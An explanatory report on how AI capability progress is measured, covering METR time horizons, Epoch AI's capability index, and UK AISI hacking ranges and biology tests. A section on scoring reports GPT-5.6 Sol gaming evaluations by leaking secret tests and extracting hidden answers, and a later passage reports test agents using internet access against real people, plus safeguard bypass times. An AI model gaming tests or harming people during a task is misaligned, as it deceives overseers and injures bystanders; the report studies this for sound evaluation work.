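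Time horizons vary widely with the kind of task. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, partly because the models saw poorly. Kwa estimates that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about two minutes. A law that refers to "a time horizon of 40 hours" without naming the kind of task would be close to meaningless.

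The horizon also can't be converted into the share of a job that AI can do. METR's tasks leave out the meetings, half-explained requests and knowledge of earlier projects that are part of an employee's work. Even in programming, doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that a company can automate. The agent may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix. Kwa argues that estimating how much an agent speeds up research would require recording how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the remaining work by hand.

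### Clean tasks and messy work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark isn't designed well enough to be the bellwether of AI progress it has become. Much of the debate about its design concerns the tasks, which have clear instructions, need no background knowledge and come with an automatic test of success. Real work often differs in all three ways. Tasks that are scored automatically also favour AI, because companies use reinforcement learning to train models on problems that software can check.

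Kwa and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. This supports using the series to follow progress, at least within the range of messiness they tested, but not reading the horizon as the length of real project that an agent can take on.

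Later work suggests that the gap is large. METR's *Notes* describe a study using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that counts a solution as correct if it passes automated tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent AI solutions that passed. Code can pass every test and still be badly written or break something that the tests don't cover.

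AI models also score lower on tests based on an organisation's own work. In November 2026, Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models with the highest ECI scores. OpenAI likewise reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own staff than on METR's original suite.

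Kwa concedes much of this. Any task that software can grade can also be used for training, so to avoid overestimating the models, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on. That is hard for a nonprofit with far less money than those companies. METR also mostly makes tasks that current models can't do but might manage within a year or two, and Kwa accepts that this could bias the results.

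### Whose hours count

A "two-hour task" is one that takes two hours for the kind of professional METR times. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are new to each task, so METR compares them to a freelancer or a new employee.

People who know a project well can complete tasks in it much faster than outsiders. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems both to outside contractors and to the people who maintained the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, so a task that takes a contractor five hours might take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. A company assessing whether an agent can replace its experienced engineers should therefore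 expect much shorter horizons than METR's.

Hours of contractor time are as good a unit as any if METR keeps using the same kind of contractor, but the unit would change if a later version relied on faster or slower people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A rule with a threshold in hours should therefore specify what kind of person is timed.

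Human completion times are harder to measure for longer tasks. Timing one person on a 40-hour task takes a week's pay, and several people have to do the task before the average is reliable. Most of METR's longer tasks already lacked human times in January 2026, and most of the times in the November suite are estimates, according to Faisal. If the estimates for long tasks are too high, they inflate the time horizons of new models but not old ones, which would make the measured trend too fast. Kwa credits a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that such an error could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

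### Failed human attempts

In the 2025 study, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. METR did not use the failed attempts to lengthen its estimates of task length or to lower the human success rate. If one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR records it as a two-hour task.

METR left out people's failed attempts when estimating how long tasks take, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. Kwa acknowledges that treating a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours would raise the estimates. Higher estimates would lengthen the models' time horizons, so leaving out the failures probably makes the models look weaker than they are.

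ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in November 2026 and found that counting the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, whose quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. This would make the newest models' progress look too slow, because their horizons depend most on the hard tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

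### When a model exploits the scoring

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR decides the score.

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these runs.

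A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves 40 properly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. If the slope is 1, the logistic formula gives a horizon of 16 × p / (1 − p) hours:

| Treatment of the 20 cheating runs | Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 11 hours |
| Leave them out | 50% | 16 hours |
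| Count them as successes | 60% | 24 hours |

There are several defensible ways to score a run in which the agent cheats. An agent that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work, which is a reason to count the run as a failure, but doing so may understate its ability because it might have been able to complete the task without cheating. For someone worried about cyberattacks, finding a hole in a test environment is also a relevant skill. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model on the same tasks and report different horizons. A regulator should require them to publish the number of cheating runs and the result under each scoring method.

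### Tasks that require judgement

Many proposed triggers are motivated by the worry that AI will take over AI research. Research includes problems whose solutions software can check, such as making a program faster, but it also takes judgement to choose which question to study and recognise a weak argument. METR added tasks that test this judgement for its November 2026 update.

In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The models had still improved, since METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" on this task a year earlier, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Evidently a design can come close to METR's standard without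 its researchers wanting to use it.

In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had already used a dataset of this kind when it tested Opus 5.5 before release. One of the five tasks it gave the model was Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026). The collection contains 287 argumentative positions and 763 critiques of them, all written by people. A human rater scored each critique from 0 to 1 for overall quality and for six other properties: centrality to the position, strength, correctness, clarity, amount of dead weight and focus on a single issue.

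*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses the same dataset to test other models, describes the scoring. The model reads a position, a critique and a short guide to rating, and then gives its own seven scores. The measure of error is a weighted average of the differences between its scores and the human rater's. If the human rater found the critique unclear, with a clarity score below 0.5, only two differences count:

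error = 0.5 × |difference in overall quality| + 0.5 × |difference in clarity|

Suppose the human rater gave a muddled critique 0.3 for overall quality and 0.4 for clarity, and the model gave it 0.7 and 0.6. The error is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. For clearer critiques, overall quality still has half the weight. Centrality multiplied by strength has a fifth, so a strong objection to a side issue scores low on that part. The other four properties share the rest.

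This is an ingenious way to score work that has no answer key, but the score measures agreement with one person, and good philosophers can disagree about an argument. A model that judged arguments better than the rater would lose points wherever they disagreed. Evaluation design has a similar problem, since METR's staff decide what is useful to METR.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them, but he thinks much more work is needed. There are only a few such tasks so far, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve. Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, told MIT Technology Review that judgement is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Moving from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year is progress, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from it.

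## Indices that combine many benchmarks on one scale

METR has to build and time every task it uses to measure time horizons. Reusing the scores that developers and testers already publish on dozens of benchmarks takes much less work.

A single benchmark can track progress for only a short time. Weak models all score near zero on it at first, and most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. But benchmark lifetimes overlap, and testers often run the same models on an old benchmark and a newer, harder one. Those models' scores make it possible to put both benchmarks on one scale.

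### Item response theory

Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams. A pupil who gets 70 percent on a hard paper may be better at maths than one who gets 80 percent on an easy paper. If enough pupils answer questions from both papers, item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can use the results to estimate each pupil's ability and the difficulty of each question (or "item").

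Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the method to AI by treating each benchmark as one item. They assumed that scores follow a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

Here a is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. When a equals d, the expected score is 50 percent. METR's time horizon formula has the same shape, with the logarithm of the model's horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the time people need for the task as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR times people to measure a task's difficulty, while Ho and colleagues infer difficulty from the models' scores.

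The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests and the rest from outside sources. The researchers then estimated the ability of each model, and the difficulty and slope of each benchmark, that best reproduced these scores. They didn't use release dates or training compute in the calculation, so they did not build in the upward trend in the results.

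Using whole benchmarks as items lets researchers include tests for which nobody has published the answers to individual questions. But it also means that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would double its weight, even though the questions were the same.

### Comparing two models that never took the same test

Suppose model P took only an easy test, model R took only a hard test, and model Q took both. Assume for now that both tests have a slope of 1. The formula then rearranges into

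a − d = ln(score / (1 − score))

so each score gives the distance between a model and a test. Set the easy test's difficulty at 0. P scored 50 percent on it, so P's ability is also 0. Q scored 80 percent, which puts it ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 above the easy test. Q scored only 20 percent on the hard test, so that test is 1.39 above Q, at 2.77 (after rounding). R scored 50 percent on the hard test, so R's ability is 2.77 as well.

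| Model | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 2.77) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | No score; formula predicts 6% | 0 |
| Q | 80% | 20% | 1.39 |
| R | No score; formula predicts 94% | 50% | 2.77 |

R is therefore 2.77 units more able than P, although they have no test in common. The comparison depends entirely on Q. If Q's developer had trained it on questions from the hard test, that test would look too easy and R would look too weak.

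The example also depends on the assumption about slopes, which four scores are too few to check. Suppose a fourth model, S, scores 90 percent on the easy test and 50 percent on the hard one. Its ability is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so the hard test's difficulty must also be 2.20. Q is then only 0.81 below the hard test and would score 20 percent on it only if that test's slope were about 1.7. R's estimated ability falls from 2.77 to 2.20, even though nobody has tested R again.

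The same thing happens in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses this method. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together when it adds data. Its *FAQ* warns that a model's score may shift slightly even if its own results haven't changed.

### How Epoch AI fixes the scale

Benchmark results determine only how models and tests compare with each other. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores, and neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Whoever builds the index therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

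Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which uses Bayesian statistics to produce a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI publishes the average and a 90 percent interval. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition, but any error in the estimated underlying gap between them affects every other model's score. For example, a later model with an ECI of 170 would drop to about 168 if new results widened that gap by 10 percent while the model's underlying distance above GPT-5 stayed the same.

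Regulators can convert an ECI score, which means nothing on its own, into expected benchmark scores. WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improved from an ECI score of 140 to 150 should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so one point represents roughly 26 days of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months.

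Ho and colleagues tested how well ability predicts the time horizon. They fitted a formula to about 60 percent of the models in METR's data and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. This fit doesn't make the ECI a measure of how much real work a model can do. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons calculated from ECI scores with horizons that companies measured on their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the calculated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

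### How new benchmarks enter

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It calculates a new benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models that also have results on other benchmarks, instead of assigning the difficulty by judgment.

The first difficulty estimates for a very hard benchmark are often poor. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the results show that the test is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. When better models take such a test, its estimated difficulty may fall, and the index scores of models that took it earlier may change too.

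The ECI has no maximum, but it still needs benchmarks that the best models can't solve. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10 and 90 percent, after adjusting them to a common range, so a model that scored 99 percent on everything would not qualify. Combining benchmarks therefore postpones saturation only as long as people keep writing harder benchmarks.

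Developers can also distort the index by publishing only their best results or by training for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI reduces selective reporting by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which include scores whether or not they are flattering. It has less protection against training for benchmarks. There is some evidence that companies do this more aggressively when anyone can download their models, which would make those models look closer to the best private ones than they are.

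### How much the choice of tests and methods matters

Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis with different rules for how many benchmarks a model must have taken to be included, and got very similar results. They also replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, which fitted the data about equally well. These checks make it less likely that the overall trend comes from one arbitrary choice, but they don't show that a different set of benchmarks would give the same trend. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

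For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves explained 81 percent of the variation on average. Claude models did better than the curves predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. If Epoch AI added several coding benchmarks to its index, Claude models would probably rise relative to Gemini models, even if the models themselves hadn't changed.

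A highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field, so an agency worried about cyberattacks could miss a dangerous model if it looked only at the general score. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and recalculates each model's ability using only the relevant benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 160. The cybersecurity index adds tests that the general one leaves out.

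Even a benchmark named for one ability can test several. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* examines benchmarks question by question to identify which abilities they measure. An agency could use this kind of analysis to choose tests for a narrower index if it could get models' answers to individual questions.

### Using the index to estimate efficiency gains

A long series of ability scores also makes it possible to estimate how quickly the training compute needed for a given ability is falling. Ho and colleagues started with three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, the models used the same algorithms and data but different amounts of compute, so the researchers could see how much ability extra compute buys. They assumed that ability rises with the logarithm of compute:

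ability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues used the average k, 0.168, for all the leading models and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for the same ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

But the central estimates for the three Llama generations varied widely, at 4, 5 and 20. Over three years, a factor of 4 a year would reduce 10^25 FLOP to 1.6 × 10^23, and a factor of 20 would reduce it to about 10^21. The direction is clear, but the estimate is far too uncertain to set a schedule for lowering a legal threshold.

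### Versions from Anthropic and METR

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI. It combines internal and external benchmarks, according to the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The scale depends on which benchmarks and models are included, so a score of 160 on the AECI can't be treated as a 160 on the ECI. Outsiders can't recalculate the AECI without Anthropic's internal results.

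METR used the AECI in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that training too closely to the benchmarks, or Anthropic's relatively slow progress in earlier years, could have inflated the figure. The index covers only tasks with checkable results, so progress on broader and less clearly defined work may not have sped up as much.

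METR has its own index, called MCI. Kinniment and colleagues cover its modelling in an appendix to their November 2026 update.

### Does the scale have a real unit?

According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, much as going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has this property, and that the ECI's equal steps come from the curve Epoch AI assumes.

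The two curves that Ho and colleagues tried show why. On the logistic curve, going from 50 to 80 percent on a test takes the same gain in ability as going from 80 to 94 percent. On the straight line, the first gain is about twice as large as the second. Both fit the benchmark data about equally well, so we can't tell from the data which comparison is right.

Lewis considers this a fairly small problem in practice. Replacing each model's ECI with its rank among all the models hardly changes the results, with a correlation of about 0.97. The bigger problem is that people design and choose benchmarks in response to the models. A test is useful to researchers if it separates the models they currently care about, so each generation of models gets tests that suit it.

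From 2024, researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies introduced models trained to reason. Lewis found that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The steeper slopes could explain part of the acceleration in April 2024 that Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Item response theory can in principle distinguish steeper benchmarks from faster progress, but only if every benchmark's scores follow the same type of curve, which Lewis doubts.

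Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and the steeper slopes have a simpler explanation. Most models in the data are recent, so they score near 100 percent on the old tests, and scores bunched at the top can make a test's slope look flatter than it is. The data are also thin. Designers of human ability tests may have hundreds of questions and thousands of people answering each one, while the ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of those models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

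The choice of unit can also change whether progress seems steady. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that increase was larger than all earlier AI progress combined. At five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, the same increase would be about six and a half points, or less than six months of progress at the recent rate. A legislator could therefore conclude that AI progress is accelerating from a chart in minutes, but not from a chart of the same models in ECI points.

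### Are rates more reliable than levels?

One reply to Lewis is that regulators can look at how fast a measure is changing instead of its level. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data supports this for time horizons, since the doubling time barely changed when the horizons changed a lot.

The ECI's zero and unit are arbitrary, but that choice doesn't affect comparisons between rates of progress. Adding 20 points to every score doesn't change the number of points gained in a year, and stretching the scale multiplies every year's gain by the same factor. Epoch AI therefore treats the number of points per year as meaningless by itself, but changes in the rate as informative. A finding that progress is twice as fast as in the previous two years would still hold with different anchor models, whereas a finding that it exceeds 14 points a year might not.

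The reply fails if the scale is stretched more in some places than in others, as Lewis suspects. Suppose the index rises from 130 to 140 in one year and from 140 to 150 in the next. If newer tests make the same real improvement look 1.5 times as large in the upper range, progress has slowed by a third while the index shows no change. METR's work on the AECI also shows why relying on rates is risky. Different choices of method gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, so whether a trigger set at "twice as fast" fires could depend on the regulator's choice of method.

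The order of the models depends much less on these choices. A regulator who wants to know whether a new model is more capable than GPT-5 needs an index that ranks the two correctly, but doesn't need a point to mean the same thing everywhere on the scale.

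## Repeated tests of dangerous capabilities

Evaluators also repeat tests of a single dangerous ability, such as hacking, on each new model, because a general index can miss a model that is dangerous in one field. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has done this since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems.

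### AISI's trend report

AISI tests models on hacking, chemistry and biology, unsupervised software work, and self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. Results improved in every area.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at the level of an apprentice | Under 9% solved (late 2023) | 50% solved |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% solved (late 2023) | Over 40% solved |
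| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% solved (early 2023) | Over 60% solved |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below the experts' score (2022) | 60% above the experts' score |

The biology figures are relative to experts with PhDs, who scored 38 percent. The best models' scores therefore rose from about 23 to about 61 percent, which left room for further improvement. The self-replication figure is an average over 11 tasks. Models did much better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. A model would have to do all of these in sequence to replicate itself, so an average of 60 percent does not mean a 60 percent chance of success.

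Software grades many of the tests. In some hacking tasks, for example, the model has to find a short piece of text hidden in the target system. For laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment, language models grade each answer from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks an essential component. AISI checked this scale by trying some of the protocols in a laboratory.

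Many of AISI's charts show the best result so far, so their lines can never fall. This is reasonable for tracking a hazard, since a dangerous model stays dangerous when a weaker one appears. But it can make noise look like progress. If five equally capable models take a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the best score will average 4.7 points above their true ability. AISI reduces the noise by having each model attempt most tasks ten times.

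The scaffold also affects the results. A leading model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points after two weeks of work on a better scaffold, with no change to the model.

### How long a hacking task models can complete

AISI also applies METR's time horizon method to hacking. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that by February the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. The two estimates aren't quite comparable, because the newer one covers only the period since late 2024, while the earlier chart went back to 2023. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

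Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, ran a separate study with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That figure is for a 50 percent success rate, while AISI's 4.7 months is for an 80 percent success rate.

To keep its results comparable, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. This is a low limit for recent models, and a well-funded attacker could use more. Even with this limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. These tasks take experts at least eight hours. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

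AISI has since expanded the set to 96 tasks, but it used only 70 of them to compare open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with older results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This gap is useful to regulators because it estimates how long defenders have before a new hacking ability becomes available to anyone, without safeguards. It may also be more robust than the scores, since AISI got the same matches between open and closed models when it used all 96 tasks and 20 times as many tokens.

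### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Breaking into a company takes many steps, but most of AISI's hacking tasks test only one skill. AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Folkerts and colleagues tested successive models on this range in a 2026 paper. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, combined their results with later ones:

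| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The number of steps completed rose long before any model finished a whole attack. If evaluators had counted only complete attacks, the first four models would all have scored zero, and the successes in April 2026 would have come without warning. The step count is also easy to explain to a legislator, because each step is a specific action in the attack.

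A simplified calculation shows why complete attacks can become common so suddenly. Suppose every step has the same chance of success and the attempt ends at the first failure:

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out, so going from step 20 to 25 may be a bigger improvement than going from 5 to 10. A regulator also can't tell from the average why a model got stuck. It may have lacked the knowledge to carry out the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan.

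The average of 22 steps for Mythos Preview probably comes from an earlier version of the model, which completed the attack in three of ten attempts. AISI got the higher figure of six in ten from a newer version. If both figures described the same ten attempts, the four incomplete ones would have averaged only seven of the 32 steps, which is implausibly few for such a strong model. A series should therefore record the exact version of each model. Sources also differ on GPT-5.5, for which AISI reports three complete attacks in ten, while Anterola and colleagues use OpenAI's figure of two.

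### More tokens, more steps

Anterola and colleagues found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million increased the average number of steps models completed on the range by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. GPT-4o's result in the table used the lower limit and the others used the higher one, so part of the rise after GPT-4o may come from the higher limit.

This is another form of the inference objection to compute thresholds. The extra compute is cheap, since a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

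Anterola and colleagues propose extra safeguards for a model once it can complete the whole attack within 100 million tokens. They want evaluators to calculate a confidence interval for the success rate and apply the rule if the lower end is above zero, so that the decision doesn't depend on "a single noisy draw". But with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model has succeeded at least once, so one complete attack is enough to trigger the rule.

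Counting a model as capable if it succeeds in any of ten attempts is defensible, because one genuine success proves that the model can do the task. But the rule can miss a capability that the model shows only occasionally. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of attempts has a 35 percent chance of failing all ten. Running 30 attempts lowers the risk of missing the capability to 4 percent but costs about three times as much.

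### Repeated tests in the United States

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, maintains its own series of scores for cyber capability. It combines results from several benchmarks using a method similar to the one behind the ECI. A rise of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with a 50 percent chance would have a 91 percent chance after gaining 400 points and a 99 percent chance after gaining 800. Unlike many published indices, CAISI's includes 95 percent confidence intervals.

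In July 2026, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. Three days earlier, Anterola and colleagues had recommended the range as unsaturated, based on a highest average of 22 steps.

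The institutes placed Kimi K3 on CAISI's scale using only one benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks about security flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Other models' scores came from a wider range of hacking tasks. CAISI gave Kimi K3 a larger confidence interval to reflect this, but a model that is unusually good or bad at this one kind of task could still be placed too high or too low.

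### A harder range that lasted one test

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The Last Ones has a planted attack path and no active defences, whereas Zero Energy has much stronger security and no planted path, so a model has to find its own way in.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at the test. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the result as a rapid advance since April.

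Success rates on Zero Energy jumped from 0 to 100 percent, so the two Astra models can only be compared by time and cost. The median successful attempt took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures also depend on OpenAI's prices and the speed of its computers, so token counts would be a steadier measure.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several reasons why real networks may be harder to attack. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. It was also small, and AISI had to turn off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. A setup mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Fixing it would make the range fairer, but new results would no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

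Other test conditions have changed too. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in a hacking test had used their internet access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and strengthened its security. By the start of October it could resume most testing, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Restricting that access was clearly right, but it could make newer models look weaker than they would have under the old conditions.

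AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do for someone who gets past those safeguards. Tracking how hard the safeguards are to get past requires a separate series. By December 2025, AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but some took much longer than others. An expert needed 10 minutes to get one model to answer forbidden questions about biology, and more than seven hours to do the same with a model released six months later. Safeguards improved much more slowly at some companies and for topics other than biology, so a single figure for safeguard strength would be misleading.

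### Biology tests and uplift trials

Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated network, called a cyber range, as often as they like. Biology has no equivalent, so they test parts of the process of making and releasing a biological weapon rather than letting people carry it out to see whether a model helps. One kind of test, an uplift trial, measures how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it.

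Anterola and colleagues collected the results for successive models:

| Model | Virology test | Long written questions about biological threats | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 30% | Partly saturated | No significant uplift |
| Claude Opus 4 | About 35% | Nearly saturated | 1.82 times |
| GPT-5 | About 41% | Saturated | No figure |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 38% | Saturated | 1.97 times |
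| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 42% | Saturated | Slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 52% | Not reported | "Modest" |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not reported | Not reported | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |

The written questions mostly test planning and knowledge of the literature, and they no longer separate the best models. The virology test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers practical knowledge that people usually pick up in a laboratory. Scores on it could still rise well above 52 percent, so it can still show which model knows more. But experts score only about 22 percent, and every model in the table had already exceeded that, so all of them would have crossed a threshold set at "expert level".

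The uplift results don't form a single series because they come from different kinds of assessment. GPT-4o's entry comes from a study by the research organisation RAND that compared attack plans people wrote with and without a language model. The figures of 1.82 and 1.97 come from Anthropic, which compared scores for laboratory protocols. For Opus 4.6, there is only a judgement that it was slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. Other companies can't easily repeat Anthropic's trials because there is no standard method for running them.

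### Why 1.82 and 1.97 are not a trend

The figure rose from 1.82 to 1.97, close to the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set before the trials to mark a dangerous level. The rise may be due to chance, because the trials were small. Anterola and colleagues also note that the figures came without confidence intervals.

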